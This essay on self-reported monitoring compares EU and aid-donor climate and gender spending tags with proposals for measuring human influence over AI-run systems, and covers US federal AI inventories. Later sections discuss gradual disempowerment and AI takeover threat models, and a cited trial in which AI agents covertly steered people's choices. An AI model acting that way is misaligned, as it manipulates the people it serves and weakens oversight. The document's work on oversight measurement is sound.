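Focal points would need more staff time than they seem to if these conditions were met. Fifty focal points who each spend one day a week on the concern use as much time as ten full-time specialists. An agency that appoints fifty without reducing their other duties has not set aside any of this time, and may get very little of it.

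## How reliable is the picture when each agency reports on itself?

Specialists and focal points can press a concern inside a department, but the government still has to find out whether the department acted on it, usually by asking the department. Asking is cheaper than sending outsiders to check, and it suits monitoring that many agencies share, because each can describe its own part while a central office adds up the answers. But outsiders who checked such reports on climate and gender spending often could not confirm them.

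### From a tag to a total

An official first scores each project or budget line. Many aid donors score climate projects with the Rio markers, which the aid committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced in 1998 to follow up the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. A project gets a 2 if cutting emissions, for example, is its main aim, a 1 if that is an important but secondary aim, and a 0 if it is not an aim. A fixed weight then turns the score into money. The European Commission's version for the EU budget counts the full cost of activities that contribute significantly to climate action, 40 percent of the cost of those that contribute moderately, and nothing for the rest. A central office then adds up the results.

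Suppose a government spends €10 million on a sea wall, €50 million on irrigation and €40 million on schools. If officials score these 2, 1 and 0, the government reports €30 million of climate spending (10 + 20 + 0), or 30 percent of the total. If one official instead scores the schools 1 because their roofs are insulated, the figure rises to €46 million, although the spending has not changed.

The OECD committee designed the markers to show whether donors were paying attention to climate, not to produce exact sums. The Commission adapted them to calculate sums because they were easy to apply and created little paperwork.

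### A fifth of the budget, or an eighth

The EU promised to spend at least 20 percent of its 2014 to 2020 budget on climate action. In June 2021 the Commission reported that the EU had spent €216 billion, or 20.1 percent. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, then reassessed every programme that supplied more than 2 percent of this total, using the same three weights as the Commission. In *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), it estimated that the EU had spent about €144 billion, or 13 percent. It called its figures indicative because the data were limited and it too had to judge how much each activity helped the climate.

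More than 80 percent of the gap came from farming, where the Commission's weights were generous. Elsewhere, similar projects got different weights. A railway project counted in full if it received money from the Connecting Europe Facility, the EU's infrastructure programme, but at 40 percent if the money came from the regional funds. The Commission also applied newer weights to the infrastructure programme's older projects, which raised the programme's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion.

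Most of the figures were for money that the Commission had planned or committed, some of which the recipients might never spend. The European Social Fund figures were for money actually spent, but the Commission had included national governments' money in them, which overstated the EU's own spending by 38 percent.

The Commission made no deduction for spending that might harm the climate. It counted 40 percent of one line of rural spending, on basic services and village renewal, as climate spending. Of 17 projects the auditors sampled from this line, two had a link to climate action and ten were local roads, which the auditors considered harmful. The French government does score unfavourable spending in its national budget. It found that 6.6 percent of the budget had a favourable effect on the environment and 1.7 percent an unfavourable one.

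### Eight percent of a very large fund

Direct payments to farmers come from a fund of €302 billion, of which the Commission counted €46 billion as climate spending. About €28 billion of that was for "greening", payments meant to reward environmentally friendly practices. The other €17.5 billion came from ordinary payments, which farmers receive mainly for the land they farm. In return they must follow certain rules, and a few of these protect the soil, which stores carbon.

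The Commission calculated the €17.5 billion in two stages. It first took 20 percent of ordinary payments, as a stand-in for the part a farmer could lose for breaking the rules. It then judged that this fifth made a moderate contribution to climate action and applied the 40 percent weight, which left 8 percent. So €800 of a €10,000 payment counted as EU climate spending, even if nothing on the farm had changed. On roughly €219 billion of ordinary payments, 8 percent comes to €17.5 billion.

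The European Court of Auditors found that penalties were well below 20 percent and often no more than a warning, and that small farmers faced none. With a penalty of 5 percent, the same calculation would give 2 percent, or €4.4 billion. The auditors counted nothing, because they considered a contribution of 8 percent insignificant. Modelling studies suggest that EU farming would emit 2.5 to 4.2 percent less without the direct payments, mainly because there would be fewer cattle, although some of those emissions would move to other countries. Counting nothing may therefore be less harsh than it seems, even if the soil rules do some good.

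The auditors accepted the €28 billion for greening as climate spending because the law mentions climate objectives, which is all the method requires. Yet an evaluation published by the Commission called the effect of greening on emissions "highly uncertain, but probably low", and other studies found that it changed farming practices on only 2 to 5 percent of farmland. So the auditors' 13 percent is probably also too high as a measure of what the money did for the climate. About half of the reported climate spending went to farming, and emissions from EU farms had not fallen since 2010.

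### Five priorities, unevenly tracked

The European Court of Auditors' *Report on the performance of the EU budget* (November 2022) compares how the budget handled five cross-cutting priorities: climate, biodiversity, gender equality, the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and the shift to digital technology. It covers 11 of the 47 spending programmes for 2021 to 2027, which together made up about 90 percent of the budget. It describes large differences between the priorities, with gender the least integrated. Only climate had spending targets in the laws of particular programmes. The Commission reported that it had fully incorporated the EU's main cross-cutting goals, although it tracked spending across the budget only for climate, biodiversity and gender.

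The Commission's trial method for tracking gender spending added a score, 0*, for spending that might affect gender equality in ways the Commission could not yet assess. In the first results, for 2021, about €332 billion had this score, while only €12 billion had gender equality as a main or significant aim. The Commission grouped the 0* programmes with those that did contribute, and reported that 95 percent of programmes contributed or potentially contributed to gender equality. EIGE's later figures showed that most of the budget had no significant bearing on gender equality, so most of the 0* spending probably had none either.

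The auditors also found that three programmes gave no reasons for their scores and 20 gave weak or general ones. The European Social Fund's successor scored 1 in one document and 0* in another, and its reported contribution to gender equality was €0.

A team in the Commission's budget department reviews the departments' figures for consistency, and the auditors confirmed that this improved their quality. Even so, in June 2022 the Commission published a figure for farm policy's climate contribution that was €8.8 billion too high because of a clerical error, which it noticed and corrected five weeks later. The auditors calculated that the corrected figure of €17.2 billion was still €8.9 billion too high because it used the old farm weights. The Commission corrected the clerical error but not this second one, which involved its own judgement about the weights.

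The Commission also did not accept the auditors' estimate for 2014 to 2020. The auditors said the Commission's total was €72 billion too high, and a month later the Commission raised it to €221 billion. A new method for farm spending has applied since 2023, according to the European Court of Auditors (2023).

### Outsiders score the projects again

Donors' aid tags are easier to check, because the OECD publishes a short description of each project. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, searched the descriptions of 636,962 aid activities for words related to climate, read the matches, and rechecked tagged projects that their search had missed. Donors had tagged a "love movie festival" and a project on the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo as relevant to climate change. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the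 credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, read the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had tagged in 2012 as helping countries adapt to climate change, without using keywords. Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023), in *Are international climate aid really climate-related?*, combined software with reading by hand.

*Are They Really Gender Equality Projects?* (Grabowski and Essick, 2020), an Oxfam report, compares public documents on 72 projects with the OECD's minimum criteria for the gender tag. The criteria include a gender analysis that informs the project's design, an explicit equality objective, and data broken down by sex.

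| Reviewers | Tagged projects they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Michaelowa and Michaelowa | 10,414 for climate, 1995 to 2008 | 31% clearly unrelated; 28% too poorly described to judge |
| Weikmans and colleagues | 5,200 for climate adaptation, 2012 | 66% not explicitly about adaptation; 8% too poorly described to judge |
| Bayramoglu and colleagues | 63,195 for climate, 2002 to 2018 | 48.6% not related to climate |
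| Grabowski and Essick | 72 for gender, from seven donors | 2 met all the minimum criteria; about a quarter had the wrong tag |

The errors were larger when measured in money. Donors claimed $10.1 billion of adaptation aid for 2012, but Weikmans and colleagues could confirm only $2.35 billion. Eight of the ten largest projects were scored too high.

The reviewers may have rejected some genuine projects, because donors' staff could have known things that the short descriptions left out. The OECD's rules require a project's documents to state the adaptation aim explicitly, but the public description is only part of those documents. Weikmans and colleagues also scored each project only once, so they could not measure how consistent their judgements were. The Oxfam sample is small, and the finding that only 2 of its 72 projects met every criterion overstates the problem, since a project can do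 useful work for women and lack one item on the list. The quarter of projects with the wrong tag is a better measure of misreporting.

Donors got the tags wrong for several reasons. Michaelowa and Michaelowa tested whether tags depended on politics as well as project content, using measures such as green parties' share of seats in parliament, and concluded that political factors had a systematic influence. They also blamed carelessness and misunderstanding of the marker. Bayramoglu and colleagues found evidence of mislabelling to win votes among less wealthy donors, but not among wealthier ones. Researchers at Germanwatch, a German environmental organisation, found that 65 percent of the adaptation tags for 2010 were wrong and pointed to hasty scoring, unclear definitions and political motives.

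Confusion about definitions seems to explain much of the 2012 result. Weikmans and colleagues sorted the wrongly tagged projects by type and found that 56 percent were environmental projects with no adaptation component, 14 percent aimed to cut emissions instead, and only 28 percent had nothing to do with climate or the environment.

### Exaggeration, mismatched definitions and gaps

These records contain three faults, and a central office that only compiles reports can correct some of them better than others.

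Agencies overstate what they do, because a high score helps them meet a target or please the public and they are seldom penalised for a wrong one. Some errors understate their work, though. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 3,254 projects that would cut emissions but had no climate tag, compared with 2,798 that had one. A compiling office cannot reliably detect exaggeration, because it sees only the scores and whatever reasons the agencies supply. It can insist on reasons, which would have identified the 23 programmes that gave weak ones or none. But someone outside the agency has to read the project's documents or visit the project to find out whether a score is right.

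Agencies also define the same thing differently, even when they are honest. When donors report their climate aid to the United Nations, they choose their own weights for projects in which climate is a secondary aim, and the weights range from 0 to 100 percent. Two donors could each put $100 million into the same irrigation scheme, and one could report $100 million in climate aid while the other reports none. A central office can correct this without inspecting projects if it has the authority to impose one definition and one weight. But its rule may be wrong, and then every agency's report would be wrong in the same way. If every EU programme had used the reasoning behind the farm payments, the total would have been more consistent but even less accurate.

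When each agency reports on itself, nobody measures totals and effects that span several agencies. No Commission department was adding up spending on digital technology across the whole budget, or subtracting the emissions that other programmes caused. In 2022 the Commission was still working on an indicator of how its total spending affected emissions. A compiling office can reveal such gaps if it has its own list of everything the reports should cover, but it cannot fill them unless somebody collects the data.

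Even a missing tag can be hard to interpret. The United States never used the score of 0 in the years that Michaelowa and Michaelowa studied, so a project without a tag might have been irrelevant to climate or might never have been checked. It tagged no projects for 2012, and its aid is missing from that year's total.

Overlaps are easier to handle. In 2021 the EU reported €17.2 billion for climate and €9.9 billion for biodiversity under its farm policy. But €5.6 billion counted towards both, so the combined total was €21.5 billion, not €27.1 billion. The auditors could work this out from the Commission's own records, and a central office with the same detail could do so every year.

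### Using what agencies know

Self-reporting covers far more than outsiders could inspect, and agencies have details that the public does not. Michaelowa and Michaelowa could not judge 2,867 tagged projects because the descriptions were too thin, though the officials who ran them presumably could have. Agencies also sometimes report bad news. The Commission's research department used data on its own planned projects to warn that its programme might miss its target of 35 percent climate spending in 2023 and 2024. The auditors also found that departments consistently and accurately marked which performance indicators were relevant to each priority, perhaps because no spending target depended on the answer. Scoring may also prompt staff to think about a concern, as the World Bank's gender tag did.

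Outsiders can keep these advantages by checking a sample of the reports. Weikmans and colleagues read all 5,200 adaptation projects and found that 66 percent of the tags were wrong. A random sample of 100 projects would usually have put that share between 57 and 75 percent. Reviewers would also need to read every very large project, since ten projects accounted for $1.8 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors claimed. Weikmans and colleagues would go further and have both the recipient country and an international committee confirm each tag. A recipient government knows what happened on its territory, but it may be reluctant to contradict a donor.

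Measuring results takes more work. The Commission rejected the auditors' 2016 recommendation to monitor how climate action was being carried out, saying it would add to national governments' paperwork. It also rejected a call for annual assessments of how farm measures affect emissions, because a meaningful answer needs several years of data. That is a good reason not to assess the effects every year, but they could still be measured over longer periods.

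Omissions are also harder to find than exaggerations. In Michaelowa and Michaelowa's data, about 2 percent of the projects without a climate tag had some relevance to climate, so a reviewer would have to read about 50 untagged projects to find one. A sample drawn only from the projects that agencies report as climate-related would contain none of these omissions.

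## What would have to be tracked to know how much influence people keep over AI-run systems?

Researchers who checked climate aid could compare each project's description with the OECD's rules for the climate marker, but there are no such rules for checking how much influence people keep over AI-run systems. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, point out that no widely accepted metrics exist. What agencies ought to record depends partly on why people might lose influence.

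### Why influence might decline

Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies, governments and cultures depend on human work in different ways. Companies need staff, and staff spend their wages on things they want, so other companies make those things. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, which gives even an undemocratic ruler some reason to keep them content. Cultures that left people unable to work or raise children tended to disappear. Cheaper AI would weaken all of these pressures, even if nobody intended it.

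One loss of influence could also lead to another. Suppose a few large companies replace most of their staff with AI. The government then collects less tax from workers and more from those companies, so it gives more weight to what the companies want. The companies ask it to drop a rule that a person must approve large contracts, and fund a media campaign against the rule. Once the rule is gone, they automate more.

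Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include only feedback that makes the problem worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted and redirected new technologies. In the example, the workers who lost their jobs might elect a government that keeps the rule. Jedlička does not think this makes AI safe, since he expects conflict over its arrival to be disruptive too. But if he is right, a record of declining influence should also include strikes, new laws and decisions to take work back from AI, because these could reverse the trend.

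In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson agrees that human labour has limited how far culture could drift from people's needs, but he doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important and distinct risk. He thinks the convincing versions either require AI that pursues the wrong goals or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. If power ends up with a few people, a single figure for "human influence" would miss it. A bank's owner may have complete control over its lending software while borrowers have none. Agencies would therefore have to record which people have influence, not only whether anyone does.

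Raymond Douglas, who wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit and colleagues, has collected other objections. People could keep their share of a growing economy by owning index funds, which hold shares in most large companies. They could use AI to defend their own interests, or the economy might grow so fast that they end up richer even with a smaller share. These objections may be right about income, but people can be rich and have little say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to restore it, and notes that it could happen amid material prosperity. Growth and income figures are therefore not enough to show how much influence people keep.

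### What to count, and who could count it

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, as well as the share of national income that goes to workers, which statistics offices already publish. This would require defining a major decision and working out who made it. If a board approves a takeover after reading a paper in which AI compared the candidates and recommended one, the minutes record a human decision. Companies also have little reason to volunteer the answer. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes IBM, Palantir and Salesforce on the loss of human agency. Salesforce acknowledges that AI could send emails that a sales manager has not approved. The quoted passages describe risks and principles but give no figures.

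A second economic measure is the amount that AI spends without supervision. A bank can see that a payment left a company's account but often not whether a person or a program started it. "Unsupervised" is also hard to define. If a manager gives a purchasing program a budget of €1 million in January and looks at the total in December, one regulator might count the whole sum as unsupervised and another might count none of it.

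Kulveit and colleagues would also compare the wealth of industries that rely heavily on AI with the wealth of those that rely on people. That comparison becomes harder as AI spreads through every industry. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that the share of firms in OECD countries using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025. Investment, adoption by firms and electricity use are recorded in separate sets of statistics, so no single indicator can capture the change.

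The proposed measures for culture are how much widely consumed content AI mainly creates, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are, and how ideas spread as AI becomes more common. The first is hard to track because many songs and articles will have both human and AI authors, software that tries to detect AI writing makes mistakes, and the platforms hold the audience figures. Relationships are even harder to measure, because people may not want to describe them in a survey and the records of their conversations belong to companies.

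One proposed measure of people's influence over the state is the complexity of legislation, on the reasoning that people cannot shape laws they do not understand. Words and cross-references are easy to count, but tax codes were hard to read long before AI, and a short law could leave the important details to software. Other proposed measures cover AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services, and how far elections still affect what governments do. AI's role in security services would be hard to track because they keep much of their work secret. Elections can also change little for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a weak economy or a divided coalition.

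| Existing body | What it could supply | What its records would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | Workers' share of income, firms using AI | Whether anyone at those firms can change what the AI does |
| Company regulator | Annual reports, sometimes board records | How far AI shaped the choice a board approved |
| Central bank and financial supervisors | Payments, models that banks and insurers use | Whether people watch over the spending and lending |
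| Media regulator | Audience figures, complaints about content | Mixed authorship, and services outside its remit |
| Health ministry | Surveys of loneliness and well-being | What people tell AI companions and how much they rely on them |
| Parliament's staff | Length and structure of bills | Whether legislators understood what they passed |
| Court administration | Number of cases in which judges use AI tools | How often judges depart from the tools' advice |
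| Electoral commission | Turnout, campaign spending | Whether a change of government changes what its AI systems do |

None of these bodies would see how a loss in one field leads to a loss in another. In the earlier example, the labour ministry sees the job cuts, the treasury sees the change in tax revenue, and a register of lobbyists lists the companies' meetings, but somebody would have to put the three records in order to notice the sequence. Nor would any of these bodies know whether people were close to a point from which they could no longer recover, a threshold that Kulveit and colleagues list among the main things to find out. A small website, *Tracking AI Influence*, makes economic, cultural and social indicators easier to compare by gathering them in one place, but it cannot include data that nobody collects.

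### Measuring influence directly

Most of the easily available figures show how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online discussion, criticizes many proposals for not separating uses that give people power from uses that take it away. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may now build things she couldn't before. An artist who types a request and picks from the results cannot predict what she will get, so she may have less control than one who paints. The discussion suggests interviewing users as well as counting them, and testing how well they can predict what a system will do.

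Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, look instead at who has the power to decide. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and count "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. If they take a third, they can settle a question without any of the people.

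The two researchers propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. In principle, that coalition could be a set of AI systems or, as Davidson fears, a handful of people. The researchers also want governments to require a minimum human presence in important decisions, and organisations to test whether they could return to human decision-making.

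The same count would miss agenda control. Suppose AI picks three of forty grant applications for a committee of five people. All ten possible three-person majorities are still human, but the committee never sees the other 37 applications. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) describes this as practically invisible. It proposes watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

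*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. Some users asked for complete scripts for personal decisions that involved their values, and appeared to follow them word for word. Others treated the assistant as an authority. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, though the researchers could not be sure why. They studied individuals because that was feasible, but a study of this kind can only show that someone relied too heavily on a chatbot, not whether citizens can still change a welfare system that AI runs.

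Much of the recent evidence on delegation comes from AI companies, which give AI a growing part of their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, shows that the published figures are hard to compare. Anthropic said that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI said in November that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday. Each company chooses its own metric and decides when to publish it. Some metrics are also near their maximum. AI already writes more than 90 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, so that figure can barely rise even if the company hands over much more authority.

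Pistillo and colleagues would ask companies which decisions they reserve for people and whether AI has ever made one of them. They would also measure how long people take to stop a problem. In one OpenAI incident, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Tracking only how quickly the review began would have missed most of the delay.

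Their most useful suggestion may be to slip deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many the people in charge reject. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. No AI company had published such a test of its human reviewers, though one is plausibly needed. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time, although that figure alone does not show how many would have chosen it anyway.

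### An insurer whose records are all correct

In this invented example, an insurer lets AI settle claims for damaged cars and homes, and employs one person to review the decisions. The AI settles 20,000 claims in the first year and 100,000 in the third. Four public bodies each have some of the relevant information.

- The labour office still counts a human claims handler.
- The financial supervisor has a record that the insurer validated its model.
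- The data protection authority has a record that a person reviews each decision.
- The ombudsman, who hears customers' complaints, receives fewer of them.

All four records are accurate and none shows a problem, but the share of decisions that the reviewer changes falls from 12 percent to 1 percent. The insurer has this figure in its logs, but none of the four bodies asks for it, and nobody asks how long she spends on each claim. If she works 1,700 hours a year, she has about five minutes per claim in the first year and one minute in the third.

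The drop to 1 percent could mean that she now approves whatever the AI proposes, or that the AI has improved and needs fewer corrections. Suppose that in the first year the AI got 15 percent of claims wrong and she caught four in five of the mistakes, so she corrected 12 percent of all claims. That rate could have fallen to 1 percent by the third year in two very different ways.

| Third year, 100,000 claims | The model improved | The reviewer stopped catching mistakes |
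|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI gets wrong | 1,250 | 15,000 |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes that reach customers | 250 | 14,000 |
| Mistakes she would catch if someone planted 200 | About 160 | About 13 |

We cannot answer the question from a drop in complaints either. Customers may complain less because the decisions are better, because the money arrives sooner, or because they cannot tell what went wrong with their claim.

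Planting 200 false claims would tell the two cases apart, as would asking an experienced handler to decide 400 random claims without seeing the AI's answers. Leaving aside cases on which reasonable handlers differ, she would disagree with about five decisions if the model had improved and about 60 if it had not. However, Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so planted cases probably make them look better than they are. One reply in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that such tests mostly catch failures somebody expected. They can also miss a reviewer who sees the mistake but keeps quiet because reporting it could expose the company to legal claims.

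Even a good result would cover only part of people's influence. The reviewer may be able to change one payment but not the rule that produced it. The insurer may no longer employ anyone who could settle claims without the AI, which would make it hard for its managers to stop using it. The result also would not show whether a customer can persuade a person to reconsider.

Any of the four bodies might find such a test helpful, but each would have reason to let the others pay for it, as with the ten agencies that had data to share.

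### How the task compares with gender and the environment

| Feature | Gender equality | Environment | Human influence over AI-run systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised constituency | Women's movements and women's agencies | Environmental groups, which can sue in some countries | Unions, consumer groups and digital rights groups, each concerned with a part |
| Agreed definition | Official definitions, with disputes over what counts as a result | Physical measures of harm, with disputes over how much weight it deserves | Several definitions of different things |
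| Existing data | Many statistics separate women and men | Long records of air, water and emissions | Figures on AI use, and private company logs |
| Legal duty | In treaties and some spending laws | In treaties and impact assessment laws | Mostly proposals |
| Agencies' own stake | They defend their policies and appointments | Their projects cause some of the harm | They use AI to make decisions themselves |
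| Speed of change | Usually years or decades | From hours to centuries | Months in some fields |

The lack of an organised constituency makes dilution more likely. Campaigners for women often won policy debates without help from a women's agency, and lawsuits forced American agencies to take environmental statements seriously. People who lose influence to AI may not object because, as Boudreaux says, the change could feel like a convenience. The insurer's customers get their money sooner and have no obvious reason to organise. Workers who lose their jobs do have a reason, and Jedlička expects people to mobilise against AI as well as for it. But if the pressure is about jobs, agencies may report on jobs and neglect who makes the decisions.

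Definitions are a second weakness. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, and *Unmitigated?* use almost the same definition of lost agency, which covers the delegation of key decisions to AI and decisions by AI that reduce human control. Either may leave people feeling disempowered, unable to shape their lives or mentally weaker. Even so, a labour office, a health ministry and a financial supervisor could each measure a different part of this definition and all believe they had done the job. The verdict on the insurer also depends on the definition used. It has clearly delegated decisions, so it fits the experts' definition, but it does not meet Sienicki and Sienicki's standard of permanent disempowerment, which concerns the direction of civilisation. A strict count of decisive coalitions would show no change, because the reviewer can still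 overrule every payment. An agency free to choose would probably pick the easiest thing to check, which is whether a review step exists.

The same problem arises in the military. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority.

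The data available on AI-run systems could make dilution less likely. An insurer's software can record every decision and every correction, whereas a transport ministry has to survey passengers to learn how a road affects women. Planting errors to test whether people catch them also produces a figure that paperwork alone cannot improve, much like the European Commission's count of the women it appointed. But access is difficult because companies own most of these records. Pistillo and colleagues report that the most extensive independent assessment so far of AI's role in a company's research was published with most of the decisive evidence redacted. Without access, agencies will tend to publish the figures they already have, such as how many firms use AI, and these can rise every year without showing whether people still make the decisions.

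The lack of a legal duty also makes dilution more likely, but legislators could fix it faster than the other weaknesses. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws on powerful AI systems largely do not require companies to disclose how much they have handed over to AI. European officials did more for gender equality where a regulation specified the steps to take, so a duty to "consider human influence" would probably achieve less than a duty to report how often reviewers change decisions and how many planted errors they catch.

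The hardest difference to correct may be that agencies have a stake in the answer. A welfare ministry that uses AI to decide benefit claims would have to report how much its own officials still decide. Ministries that build roads have a similar conflict over the environment, but a report that officials decide little could also cast doubt on the legality of thousands of past decisions. Exaggeration, one of the three faults that auditors and researchers found in self-reporting, is therefore especially likely here. Douglas also worries that governments might have an incentive to reduce human influence in the long term. But officials who work with AI every day know when a review has become a formality, and could tell an outsider who asked in confidence.

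A sudden change can attract public attention, which would work against dilution, while a slow one may get less attention than more visible problems. In Sahoo's (2026) simulation, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, governments that favour visible crises lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Those numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about any real government.

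Fast change also makes standards go out of date. At the World Bank, the gender tag took about six years to lose most of its meaning. A rule that a person must review every claim could lose its meaning sooner, because the number of claims grows fivefold while the number of reviewers stays the same. Boudreaux stresses trends over single readings for this reason, and a trend needs an early starting point. A regulator who first asked the insurer for its figures in the third year would learn that the reviewer changes 1 percent of decisions, but not that she used to change 12 percent.

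## How has oversight of AI fared where it was divided among existing bodies?

The United States, Britain and the European Union have all begun to oversee AI, mostly through bodies that already existed. American federal agencies list their own uses of AI, British regulators apply shared principles in their own fields, and each EU country chooses who enforces the Union's AI law. None of these arrangements directly measures human influence over AI-run systems. They provide evidence only on practical matters that tracking would depend on, such as whether agencies report fully, use the same definitions and have their reports checked.

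### What American agencies have to list

President Trump first ordered agencies to publish lists of their AI uses in December 2020, and Congress wrote the duty into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, issues the instructions. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency must list every use that it is developing, piloting or running, or has recently retired, whether it built the software or bought it. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research are exempt. An agency can keep an entry out of its public list if the law protects the information, but not to avoid embarrassment.

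Agencies can report twenty common uses of AI together, such as drafting documents, sorting incoming email and summarising long reports, without describing each one. Listing them separately would swamp the inventory. But a summary can influence an official's decision, much as a shortlist of grant applications influences a committee's, and the inventory doesn't show which decisions relied on a summary.

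The rules are stricter for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Once such a use is fully running, the agency has to answer nine more questions, mostly by choosing from a menu. They include whether it tested the AI first, whether anyone independent reviewed it, whether staff have enough training to interpret its output, and whether people can appeal. None of the questions covers how often staff reject the AI's output, how long they spend on each case or how many appeals succeed. An agency could therefore answer all nine truthfully without knowing whether its staff still make the decisions.

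### Errors in the early lists

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked agencies' 2022 lists of their AI uses. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 20 of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, about 200 of them in operation. Five agencies gave full information on every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Two had listed things they later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including the Office of Management and Budget, which had not yet told agencies how to buy and use AI.

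The Department of Homeland Security has both overreported and underreported its uses of AI. One of the two cybersecurity uses it had listed was not AI, and it acknowledged to GAO that it did not check whether a use was AI before listing it. In February 2025 the department's inspector general found that it had at first left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including a facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

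### Three times as many entries

The lists have since grown quickly. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Brookings. It is unclear how much of this growth is new AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told the trade publication FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. NASA had started to include research projects it previously left out (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Other agencies added about 1,000 entries, though some of those may also reflect clearer instructions.

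Some agencies do not assign permanent identification numbers to the entries in their lists of AI uses, so outsiders cannot always follow a system from one year to the next. This makes the lists a poor source for trends. Among the uses that are fully in operation and whose development agencies have explained, 72 percent involve contractors, so a supplier may own the logs that would show how often staff overrule the AI.

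### When is AI the principal basis for a decision?

Under President Biden, the stricter rules applied to AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. In 2025 the Trump administration changed the test to whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision. Of the AI uses that agencies listed in 2024, 16.5 percent met the old test. In 2025, 12.3 percent counted as high-impact under the new one, although the number rose from 351 to 445 because the lists were longer.

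Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years. Of those that had counted as risky in 2024, 175 kept the stricter status and 32 lost it, including tools the FBI uses to sort threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category for AI that OMB presumes is high-impact but the agency has decided is not.

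An agency can't apply this test properly without knowing how much influence people have. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to recommend whether to grant 10,000 applications, and an official signs every decision. If officials depart from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases, the AI is probably not the principal basis for the decisions. If they depart from it in 1 percent, it may well be, unless they study each case and happen to agree. But the agency can classify the tool without finding out how much the officials rely on it, by pointing to their signatures.

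Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many more systems, including some harmless ones, and agencies would have more forms to complete. But the narrower test for high-impact AI leaves out tools that determine what people see. The Environmental Protection Agency uses machine learning to rank the scientific papers that its staff review when they revise air quality standards, and does not class this as high-impact (National Law Review). In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

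### A deadline with consequences

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put safeguards in place for their high-impact uses of AI or end those uses, a stronger incentive than most of the gender and environmental duties ever had. At the time, by Brookings' count, more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information.

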